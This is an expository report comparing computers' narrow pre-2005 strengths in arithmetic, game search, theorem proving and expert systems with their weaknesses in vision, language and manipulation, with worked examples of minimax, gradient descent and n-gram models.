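# Narrow computer abilities before 2005 and progress since then in vision, language and robotic manipulation

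## What is being compared and how ability is measured

For most of the history of electronic computing, computers could calculate, sort and search far faster than any person, but they were far worse than people at nearly everything else. They could barely recognise an object in a photograph, hold a conversation or pick something up. This began to change around 2005. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data instead of using hand-written rules, improved computers' vision and then their use of language. Robots' ability to handle varied objects improved more slowly.

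For decades, computers were far better at arithmetic than at recognizing images. ENIAC, completed in 1946, weighed 30 tons and used 18,000 electronic tubes (US War Department, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described*, 1946). It could multiply 360 pairs of ten-digit numbers in one second (American Physical Society). Some sixty years later, *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a security test based on the assumption that computers could not tell cats from dogs. The test showed website visitors twelve photographs and asked them to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds.

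Picking up a cup is hard for a machine too. In *Toward Robotic Manipulation*, the roboticist Matthew Mason (2018) writes that the first lesson of robotics is "manipulation is hard". This runs against everyday experience because almost every human is good at it. Moravec's paradox is the general observation that adult reasoning proved easier to automate than a small child's perception and movement.

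### The phrase "idiot savant"

Writers on computing have often likened this uneven profile to that of an "idiot savant". The phrase began as a clinical label in the nineteenth century, when "idiot" was an accepted legal classification for severe intellectual disability. Dawson (2012), in *The idiot savant story*, found it in an 1870 paper by Édouard Séguin, who wrote dismissively of "the useless protrusion of a single faculty". By 1875 George Grabham had disputed, in the *British Medical Journal*, Séguin's view that such cases came almost entirely from wealthy families. Much of the medical literature credits the London physician John Langdon Down with coining the phrase in 1887, probably wrongly. Down's own text fits the earlier date, since it refers to children for whom the term "has been given" and doesn't claim the term as his.

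One of Down's patients, a boy of about twelve, could multiply two three-digit numbers as quickly as Down could write them. After two and a half years of almost daily conversation, the boy could not give Down's name.

Clinicians now use the term "savant syndrome" instead of the older, offensive phrase. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (2018) defines it as remarkable talent in one or more domains, such as music or memory, alongside a developmental condition such as autism.

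People were calling computer programs "idiot savants" by the 1980s. In *The State of the Art*, Johnson (1984) wrote that John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, hoped for programs that would be more than "idiot savants, experts in one, narrow discipline". The term referred to expert systems, programs that applied a long list of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. A few years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined an idiot savant in the *Glossary* of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* as "a system or person" with high skill in one small area and impairment elsewhere.

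After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators took comfort in the idea that it was a mechanical idiot savant. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, partly agreed, since Deep Blue could not even play checkers. But a chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and the possible sequences multiply so fast that no machine could play well by blind search alone. Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge, which its builders had encoded as rules of thumb. Van Gelder concluded that it had real intelligence, but only in one formal domain.

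A formal domain, in van Gelder's sense, is one where every position and move is well defined and nothing outside the game matters. In ordinary life, by contrast, the right reply to "How are you doing?" depends on who asked, where and in what tone. This distinction lets us define a less loaded term, the *savant profile*, as very high ability in a few formal tasks and little or none in ordinary ones. The term describes performance and leaves open whether the machine thinks.

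The human analogy is imperfect because early computers' abilities were more lopsided than those of the people the profile is named after. Down's young calculator could recognise a face and presumably lift a cup, but early computers could do neither.

A *narrow system* is a program that does one kind of task and cannot carry its skill to another. The term describes a single program, whereas the savant profile describes what computers as a class could do. Mycin, an expert system for diagnosing infections, is a standard example of a narrow system. It contained rules linking bacteria to symptoms and test results but, as Johnson points out, no model of the human body. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned that such programs often contained no explicit statement of the limits of their knowledge, so a user could get a confident answer to a question outside those limits.

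### Vision, language and manipulation

*Vision* here means identifying what is in a camera image and where it is. Naming the animal in a photograph is a simple case, and tracing the outline of every object in a street scene is a harder one. *Language generation* means producing new text that suits the occasion rather than retrieving a stored reply. The best current systems for this are language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text and generate text by predicting one piece after another.

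*Manipulation* is harder to define. Mason considers several definitions and settles on an agent's control of its environment through selective contact, or, in plainer words, moving or changing objects by touching them. A broader definition, whatever an agent does to move things other than itself, would include an automatic door. Requiring selective contact excludes the door, but a definition based on movement still leaves out polishing a table or resting a hand on papers to stop them blowing away.

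Manipulation covers much more than grasping. In a 14-second clip of the television cook Julia Child slicing a potato, Mason counted more than 40 separate moving objects, nearly all of them slices, although Child grasped only the knife.

*Locomotion* is moving one's own body, as in walking or running. The border between locomotion and manipulation isn't sharp. A physicist could describe walking as pushing the Earth backwards, and a dung beetle rolls its ball with much the same leg movements it would use to walk on it. The distinction still matters at human scale, because a robot that can control its limbs against the ground well enough to run may still be unable to button a shirt.

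Factory arms need separate treatment because, by Mason's definition, they do manipulate. An arm that spray-paints car doors works with a precision and repeatability that no person can match. Mason credits this to the intelligence of the system's engineers, who ensure that the arm meets the same situation every time. *The Mechanics of Manipulation* (Mason 1985) observed that many robot operations remove uncertainty about an object's place and shape by purely mechanical means, without sensors. A chute that turns every bolt the same way up is one example. An arm that repeats a fixed path past such a chute performs scripted motion, which is useless if the bolts are in a heap on a table. Computers lacked the ability to manipulate objects whose shape and position vary, so the evidence on robots has to measure that ability.

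### How a neural network learns

People can state the rules they follow to multiply two numbers, so a programmer can give those rules to a computer, but nobody can state the rules they use to recognise a cat. RTÉ's *A (very) brief intellectual history of AI* (2018) gives this as one reason why vision and language were hard to program for so long. Training a neural network avoids the problem by adjusting the network's numbers until its answers fit a set of examples.

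The numbers are *weights*, and each one sets how strongly one simple unit affects another. The smallest possible network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w* to produce its output. Suppose that one training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6, and that *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, so the error (output minus correct answer) is −4. The training procedure then makes a small correction:

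new *w* = old *w* − 0.1 × error × input

The learning rate, 0.1, keeps the step small. Error times input is the slope of half the squared error with respect to *w*, so the rule moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Here *w* rises from 1 to 1.8 and the output from 2 to 3.6. A second correction brings *w* to 2.28 and the output to 4.56, and a third brings the output to about 5.14. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error. After ten steps *w* is about 2.99, and the network has in effect learned to multiply by three without a programmer writing that rule.

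Given the input 5, which was not in its training data, the network now outputs about 14.9. The training example isn't enough to determine whether that is correct, because turning 2 into 6 fits both "multiply by three", which gives 15 for an input of 5, and "add four", which gives 9. The network learned to multiply because it could not perform any other operation.

Real networks face the same difficulty on a huge scale. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the method, explains in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that examples alone are never enough and that a network's design has to include some assumptions. A convolutional network, the type behind much of the progress in vision, builds in the assumption that a cat remains a cat when it shifts slightly within the picture. Researchers judge a network on examples it has not seen, because a network that has only memorised its training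 pictures will fail on them.

Large networks have millions or billions of weights in many layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. Training calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. The correct answers for photographs are usually labels that people have written. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, which the text itself supplies, so almost any writing can be used for training.

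### Benchmarks, levels and rates

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems over time. The cat and dog photographs became a benchmark. When the test was new, a program that relied on colour labelled 56.9% of the pictures correctly, against 50% for guessing. The designers surveyed the research literature and vision experts at Microsoft, and predicted that beating 60% would be difficult without a significant advance. A year later Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, reached 82.7%. By 2013 the contest platform Kaggle had set the same task as a public challenge for deep learning, and BigDATAwire (2013) cited Golle's figure as the state of the art.

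A success rate means little without the score that guessing would achieve, a human score and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters most for robots, because each one takes time on physical equipment. A robot that succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to roughly 82% to 95%.

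The *level* of an ability is how well systems perform at a given date, and its *rate of improvement* is how fast that level changes. People often confuse the two. A robot that goes from 20% to 60% on a folding task in one year has improved much faster than an image classifier that goes from 97% to 98%, but it is still bad at folding. People also often think progress has stopped when scores approach 100%, because the scores can barely rise further even if the systems continue to improve on harder material.

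Even on a single benchmark, the size of an improvement depends on the unit. The increase from 56.9% to 82.7% is a gain of about 26 percentage points, and it cut the error rate by a factor of 2.5. On the actual test, which required twelve correct answers in a row, it raised the chance of passing from about 0.1% to 10.3%, roughly ninety times higher. Comparing vision with language or manipulation is harder because their benchmarks share no unit. One attempt at a common scale is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the system succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time.

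### How small errors add up

The twelve-photograph test is an example of compounding. If a task has *n* steps, each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, a task with ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only about 60% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
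|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

This is why a system can look impressive in a short demonstration and still be useless for a long job. It also shows how well people see. To pass the cat test 99.6% of the time, a person must classify about 99.97% of the photographs correctly, making only about one mistake in 3,000, whereas Golle's program made about one in six.

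The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system gets no second chances, and both assumptions often fail. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the hard cases. If a system can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it completes ten steps about 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. The ability to recover can therefore help more than a few extra points of accuracy. Some failures permit no retry, however. For example, a robot that drops a glass usually cannot try again with that glass.

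### Why 2005

This report uses 2005 as its dividing line because of the history of deep learning. Bengio writes in Scientific American that by the mid-2000s interest in neural networks was at its lowest in decades, and serious scientists had almost given up on human-level machine intelligence. He dates the turnaround to 2005, when a group with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to overcome the obstacles to training networks with more than two or three layers.

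The change was gradual. The group trained deeper networks in 2006, one layer at a time, and found a better method in 2011. Graphics processors, designed for video games, made computing ten times faster, and large collections of labelled pictures became available. The first products, for understanding speech, arrived in 2012. Some progress after 2005 came from methods other than deep learning. Golle's 2008 classifier, for example, applied support-vector machines, an older learning method, to measurements of colour and texture.

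## What computers did well before 2005

### Arithmetic

The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, the booklets gunners used to look up what angle to set for a given distance. According to *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute the path of a shell that flew for 60 seconds, while ENIAC took 30 seconds.

The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours as the time a person needed to calculate one trajectory, and APS News gives up to 40, so ENIAC was between about 1,400 and 4,800 times faster. Machines were faster than people at this job even before electronic computers existed. The differential analyzer, a mechanical device that represented quantities by continuous motion instead of digits, took about 15 minutes per trajectory, although it often broke down near the end of a long run and lost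 the work.

ENIAC ran in fixed cycles of 200 microseconds. One cycle was long enough for an addition, which gives 5,000 additions a second. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers took 13 cycles, by a method close to the one children learn at school. The multiplying unit had a built-in table of products up to 9 × 9. In each cycle it multiplied the whole of one number by a single digit of the other, and it added the tens figures and the units figures of the products to two separate running totals. Here are the steps for 647 × 38:

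| Step | Products from the table | Added to the "tens" total | Added to the "units" total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 647 × 3 (worth 30) | 18, 12, 21 | 11,200 | 8,210 |
| 647 × 8 | 48, 32, 56 | 4,350 | 826 |
| Totals | | 15,550 | 9,036 |

In the top row, for example, the tens figures of 18, 12 and 21 are 1, 1 and 2, and the units figures are 8, 2 and 1. The zeros put these figures in the right columns. Finally, adding 15,550 and 9,036 gives the answer, 24,586.

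None of these steps requires judgement. A small table and a rule for carrying cover every multiplication. The machine also did not have to recognise the digits, because operators fed them in on punched cards.

Arithmetic also suits electronics because digits can be copied exactly. ENIAC represented a digit by the presence or absence of pulses, so a small drift in a tube's voltage left the number unchanged. Long calculations depend on this because errors compound. A 30-second trajectory took 150,000 cycles. If one bad cycle ruins the result, a machine has to make fewer than about one error in 200,000 cycles to get even half of its trajectories right. Weik records that ENIAC's early error-free runs were short. In its last six years, it ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week.

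By the early 1960s the IBM 7094 could do 15 million additions a minute, 50 times ENIAC's rate. A description from the time, reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, equates that minute's output with a year's work for someone at an adding machine. This overestimates the person's speed, since matching it would take two additions a second for 2,000 hours.

Early computers were fast but inflexible. Preparing the original ENIAC for a new problem took weeks of moving cables, setting switches and checking. Later computers stored their programs in memory, which removed most of that delay, but a programmer still had to spell out every step.

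### How a program searches a game

Unlike arithmetic, where there is only one correct next step, checkers and chess require a player to choose between moves, and nobody has a formula for the best one. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, described the standard method. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards from the scores to choose a move.

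Suppose that the machine has three possible moves and that the opponent has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for the machine:

| Machine's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Score the machine can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 6 | 4 |
| B | 2, 9, 8 | 2 |
| C | 5, 1, 9 | 1 |

The highest score is 9, but the program can get it only if the opponent cooperates. A sensible opponent would answer B with the reply worth 2 and C with the reply worth 1. So the program finds the lowest score in each row and picks the row where that score is highest, which is A. This is the *minimax* rule. In a deeper search, the program applies it at every level, taking the minimum on the opponent's moves and the maximum on its own.

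The program can reach the same answer by scoring fewer positions. After calculating that A guarantees 4, it scores the opponent's first reply to B, which leads to 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, so the program skips the other two replies. Under C, the first reply scores 5, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 1 and the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine. This method, called *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the value of the best move.

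The saving grows quickly with depth. If each position offers *b* moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, full minimax scores about *b*ᵈ positions. In the best case alpha-beta needs only about *b*^(*d*/2), so a program can look twice as far ahead for the same work. The program gets near the best case only if it examines strong moves first. If it had started with C in the example, it would have had to score all three positions in that row.

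### Checkers: Samuel's program and Chinook

Search helps a program choose good moves only if the program scores the positions where the search stops well. Samuel's checkers program multiplied measurements of the position, such as each side's freedom to move, by weights that set their importance, then added the results. It scored piece advantage separately, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces.

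The program adjusted most of the weights itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and changed the weights to reduce any difference. This resembles the weight correction in a neural network. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it. But Samuel supplied the list of 38 measurements it could choose from, and he had no satisfactory way of making the program generate its own. He also couldn't define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use precisely enough to program them. He expected neural networks to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks engineers could build in 1959 were far smaller than those of animals.

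In 1962 Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called one of the country's foremost players. His tournament record didn't support that description. The University of Alberta page shows that Nealey made a beginner's mistake in a drawn position, then missed a chance to recover the draw when the program blundered. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship, and Samuel conceded in his follow-up paper that it still could not outplay masters. The program's reputation from the Nealey game survived these losses. In 1992 a Canadian research-council official explained why a grant application for work on checkers had been rejected by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

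Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a checkers program called Chinook in 1989. In 1992 Chinook lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by two wins to four, with 33 draws. Tinsley had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, so it did not establish which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007).

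The checkers program Chinook combined alpha-beta search with a database of endings. Schaeffer and colleagues built the database by computer, marking every position with one piece on the board as a win, loss or draw, then using those results to mark every position with two pieces, and so on. By 2005 they had reached ten pieces and 39 trillion positions. They searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the database, and so proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

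The proof that either player can always force a draw in checkers appeared in 2007, but it belongs with the older successes because it did not use deep learning. The forward search had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million. To prove that a player can always draw, a program must consider every move the opponent might make but needs only one good reply to each.

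### Chess: Deep Blue

Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match, over all searches longer than a minute. About 100 million was typical of sharp positions and 200 million of quiet ones. Its speed is usually given as 200 million, and slides from the Hot Chips conference give that figure as the average.

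Even that speed would have been too slow without pruning. In three minutes Deep Blue examined every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves. With 35 legal moves per position, a full minimax search to that depth would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions and take about 850 years at 126 million positions a second. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would cut this to about 15 seconds. Deep Blue also spent part of its three minutes following forced sequences, such as a string of checks, well beyond the basic depth.

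After the 1996 defeat, Deep Blue's designers thought its search was already good enough and spent most of the next year on the scoring function. They increased the number of features the function recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly in response to weaknesses that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. They also increased the number of special-purpose chess chips from 216 to 480. Kasparov, by a common estimate, considered only about two positions a second. Winning a six-game match by one point is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but much stronger evidence that a computer could play at that level.

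### Proofs and symbolic algebra

In a proof, as in a game, each step must follow fixed rules, and the difficulty lies in choosing among the legal steps. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backward from the target theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would yield it. This usually left a smaller statement to prove. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

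Other programs manipulated algebraic expressions instead of numbers. Differentiation is easy to program because a few rules handle any ordinary formula. Integration, the reverse operation, often requires a good guess. To integrate *x*·exp(*x*²), for example, a student has to notice that *x* is half the derivative of *x*², which leads to ½exp(*x*²). James Slagle's program SAINT (1961) tried a table of standard forms, then transformations that usually help, then more speculative ones. It solved 84 of 86 problems, most of them from calculus exams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the end of the 1960s, Robert Risch replaced much of the guesswork with a systematic procedure. For many formulas, it either finds the integral or shows that the integral can't be written as a combination of standard functions, as with exp(*x*²).

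The Logic Theorist and SAINT mostly repeated what people could already do. In 1996 a program settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for about sixty years. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had conjectured in the 1930s that all its laws follow from three. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference when statements are joined by "or". The third, with + for "or" and *n* for "not", is:

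*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

It is easy to check that ordinary logic obeys this equation, but hard to prove the converse, that anything obeying the three laws must obey all the others. Robbins could not prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that his program EQP found a proof of the Robbins conjecture on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had shown by hand that the conjecture would follow if every Robbins algebra contained two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). Starting from the assumption that no such pair existed, EQP derived equations until it reached a contradiction. McCune then used the result to guide another program, Otter, to a fully detailed proof, and a third program, simple enough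 for people to inspect, checked every step. People had chosen the problem and reduced it to a more manageable one, and EQP found the missing argument.

### Mycin and the limits of expert systems

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed Mycin, an expert system for infections. Medicine has no official rulebook, so they had to write the rules themselves, and Mycin eventually held about 500. One rule was roughly that if an organism keeps a violet dye in the Gram stain test, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

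Mycin worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the organism was a streptococcus, it looked up the rules that ended in "streptococcus", used other rules to check their conditions, and prompted the doctor for anything it could not derive. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, Mycin added 40% of the gap between 0.7 and 1 (full certainty), giving 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

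Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of Mycin in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. Eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found 65% of Mycin's treatments acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Mycin and each doctor received 80 judgements, so Mycin led the best of the five by two. Ten patients are too few to rank Mycin above the doctors, but the test shows that a list of rules could match specialists on one kind of infection.

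The rules did not prevent errors outside that domain. In 1984 John McCarthy reported that Mycin, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before then. Any doctor would know to replace the lost fluid at once. Mycin had no rule for this and, without a model of the body, could not infer it.

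Engineers could add a rule about fluids, and expert systems grew this way, but each new rule covered only the cases its author had thought of. A programmer can write down all the rules of chess, but the list of facts that might matter to a sick person has no obvious end.

### What the successes had in common

In 1959, Samuel set out some of the conditions for success. He wanted a task with a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Chess, algebra and ballistics all meet his conditions. Mycin did well as long as its users kept to a small area of medicine that came close to meeting them.

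These conditions were not enough for Go. Its rules are simpler than those of chess and its positions are just as exact, yet in 2001 the best programs still played at amateur level. The board has 361 points, which gives far too many moves for deep alpha-beta search. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but nobody had found an equally simple and reliable way to score a Go position. The older methods needed either a scoring function that people could write down or a search short enough to work without a good one.

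Backgammon was a partial exception. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, on about 1.5 million games against itself, and it reached the level of the best human players. Training set the network's roughly 50,000 weights, so Tesauro did not have to set them by hand. But he had an unlimited supply of perfectly realistic practice games, because a computer can reproduce everything about backgammon that affects the result.

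In all these cases, people also had to see and handle things for the computer. Opponents of Samuel's program entered their moves with switches or punched cards, and Nealey mailed his on postcards. A member of IBM's team sat across the board from Kasparov and moved Deep Blue's pieces. Before Mycin could apply its rule about streptococci, someone had to examine the bacteria under a microscope and report that they were round.

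## What computers could not do before 2005

Computers needed these human helpers because they could not see, follow ordinary language or handle objects. Researchers began work on all three problems in the 1950s and 1960s, and many expected quick results.

### Vision

In *The Summer Vision Project*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1966) asked a group of summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build "a significant part of a visual system". The goal for July was a program that could analyse pictures of balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packets, then to tools and cups. Papert divided the work among eleven people and asked for only part of a system, although people often say he expected one student to solve vision in a summer. Almost forty years later, computers still could not reliably recognise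 tools and cups in ordinary photographs.

MIT researchers planned to have a computer find regions of uniform colour or texture, trace their boundaries and compare the shapes with stored descriptions. This method suited plain blocks, and the researchers concentrated on them for years. In 1968 one of them, Adolfo Guzman, wrote a program that sorted the regions of a line drawing into separate blocks.

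In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently worked out why corners are informative in line drawings of blocks. Each line represents a ridge, a groove, or an outline with the block on its left or its right. With four possible labels per line, an arrow-shaped corner where three lines meet has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. If every corner of the real blocks joins exactly three flat faces, only 3 of the 64 can occur. Each line must keep the same label along its whole length, so the choice at one corner limits the choices at the next, and often only a few interpretations of the drawing remain.

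This made seeing blocks a matter of exact rules and a search. Photographs of ordinary scenes don't fit those rules. A photograph contains brightness values instead of lines, and programs that searched for edges missed faint ones and reported false ones at shadows and stains. The rules also relied on flat surfaces, which some ordinary subjects, such as cats, don't have.

By the late 1990s many researchers were matching small patches of a picture instead of whole outlines. David Lowe introduced the best-known method, SIFT, in 1999. It picks out distinctive spots, divides the area around each into 16 squares, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each square. The resulting 128 numbers change little when the camera tilts or moves back. Researchers call such measurements *hand-designed features* because a person chose what to measure.

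With SIFT, a computer could find a particular toy on a cluttered table. Recognising chairs in general was much harder, because two chairs may have very few matching patches. In 2004 Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona published a test of this, Caltech-101, with pictures of 101 kinds of object. Given 15 training pictures of each kind, their program named fewer than 20% of new pictures correctly. In 2005 Alexander Berg, Tamara Berg and Jitendra Malik reached about 45%. Guessing would score about 1%, so this was real progress, but the pictures were easy because most showed a single object near the centre with little clutter.

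Computers did much better when there were few categories and plenty of examples. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, it misread 0.95% of 10,000 new ones. At that rate, about one five-digit number in twenty would contain a mistake, which is too many for a bank.

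The cheque-reading system that LeCun's group built around such networks got round this by passing doubtful cheques to people. In a test on 646 cheques with machine-printed amounts, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and left the other 17%. To save banks money, it needed to read only half of the cheques at that error rate. Banks began using it in 1996, and it was soon reading several million cheques a day.

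Face detection was the other big success. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a detector that could process 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer. It moved a window across the picture, at many sizes, and tested whether each window contained a face. The tests compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. A learning procedure chose about 6,000 of these comparisons using roughly 5,000 labelled faces.

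Running 6,000 comparisons on every window would have been too slow, so Viola and Jones arranged them in stages. The first stage used only two comparisons and discarded about half of the windows that contained no face. Later stages soon discarded most of the rest, so the average window needed only about ten comparisons. On 130 photographs containing 507 faces, the detector found about 90% of the faces and raised about 50 false alarms in some 75 million windows. But it worked only on upright faces turned towards the camera, and it could not tell whose they were.

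### Translation by rules

Translation was an early test of whether computers could use language. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, mostly about chemistry, and the machine printed translations such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

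The rules relied on codes in the dictionary. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, *general mayor*. The dictionary gave *mayor* the code 110 and *general* the code 21. When the program reached a 110, it checked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. The program also used word endings to choose between some double meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", but the program translated *uglya* as "coal" and *ugla* as "angle".

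Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computer translation might be working in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

In 1966, *Language and Machines*, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences' ALPAC committee, concluded that no computer had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing improved the machine translations, but in the committee's own trial it took as long as translating from scratch.

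The committee printed samples from four systems. One, essentially the Georgetown program, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". Another translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The 1954 translations were more readable because the designers had chosen simple sentences.

A larger dictionary made the problem worse, because it gave more words several meanings and the right choice often depended on the subject. The linguist Victor Yngve, whom ALPAC quoted, called this a "semantic barrier". *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) gives an example in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", or "because they advocated revolution". The two sentences have the same grammar, but "they" means the councilmen in the first and the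 women in the second. A translator into French has to know which, because French has separate masculine and feminine words for "they".

ALPAC's verdict was partly economic, since the committee found no shortage of human translators and so saw little practical need for machines. Yngve still expected that fully automatic translation would one day be possible. By 1967, according to Nelson (1967), only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

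### ELIZA and SHRDLU

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that could keep up a conversation without knowing anything about its subject. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a template. One template replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and kept the words that followed, whatever they meant, so "I am very unhappy" became "How long have you been very unhappy".

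Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users supplied most of its apparent understanding in the same way. Winograd pointed out that its answers were silly or meaningless when the templates did not fit.

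Winograd took the opposite approach with his program SHRDLU, which had detailed knowledge of a very small world: toy blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table. A user could type an instruction to pick up a block bigger than the one the simulated hand was holding, and SHRDLU would compare the blocks' recorded sizes to find one. It could also answer questions about what it had done earlier and why. Its grammar rules could use facts about the scene while analysing a sentence, which helped to resolve ambiguities.

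SHRDLU's sample conversation is still impressive, but it makes the program look more capable than it was. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through the dialogue line by line. A question outside the dialogue had only "some probability" of getting an answer. Extending the program to a kitchen or a hospital would have meant writing down all the relevant facts about that setting, the same difficulty that limited expert systems.

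### Counting words instead of writing rules

An *n-gram model* needs neither grammar rules nor facts about the world. It predicts the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words, using counts of how often each word followed them in a collection of text. Suppose that the whole collection is: "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the mouse. The mouse ate the cheese." A two-word model (*n* = 2) would use these counts, among others:

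| Word | What came next |
|---|---|
| the | cat (2), mouse (2), dog (1), cheese (1) |
| mouse | ate (1), end of sentence (1) |
| ate | the (1) |
| cat | chased (1), end of sentence (1) |
| cheese | end of sentence (1) |

"The" appears six times and "mouse" follows it twice, so the model gives "mouse" a probability of 2/6 after "the". It multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of a sentence. If we take the opening "the" as given, "the mouse ate the cheese" has a probability of 2/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36, and "the mouse ate the cat" has a probability of 2/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 2/6 × 1/2, which is also 1/36. The model cannot give the sensible ending a higher probability because, after the second "the", it uses no information about the mouse or the eating.

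A three-word model would get this right, since only "cheese" follows "ate the". But it fails in the same way when the word that matters is further back. After "The keys that my brother left on the table", the next word should be "are", not "is", but the model uses only "the table" to predict it.

Counting much longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because most of them never occur in the collection. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM counted sequences in about 366 million words of English. They estimated that 14.7% of the three-word sequences in new text would be missing from their counts. When a sequence was missing, programs could use a shorter one, but then they had even less context.

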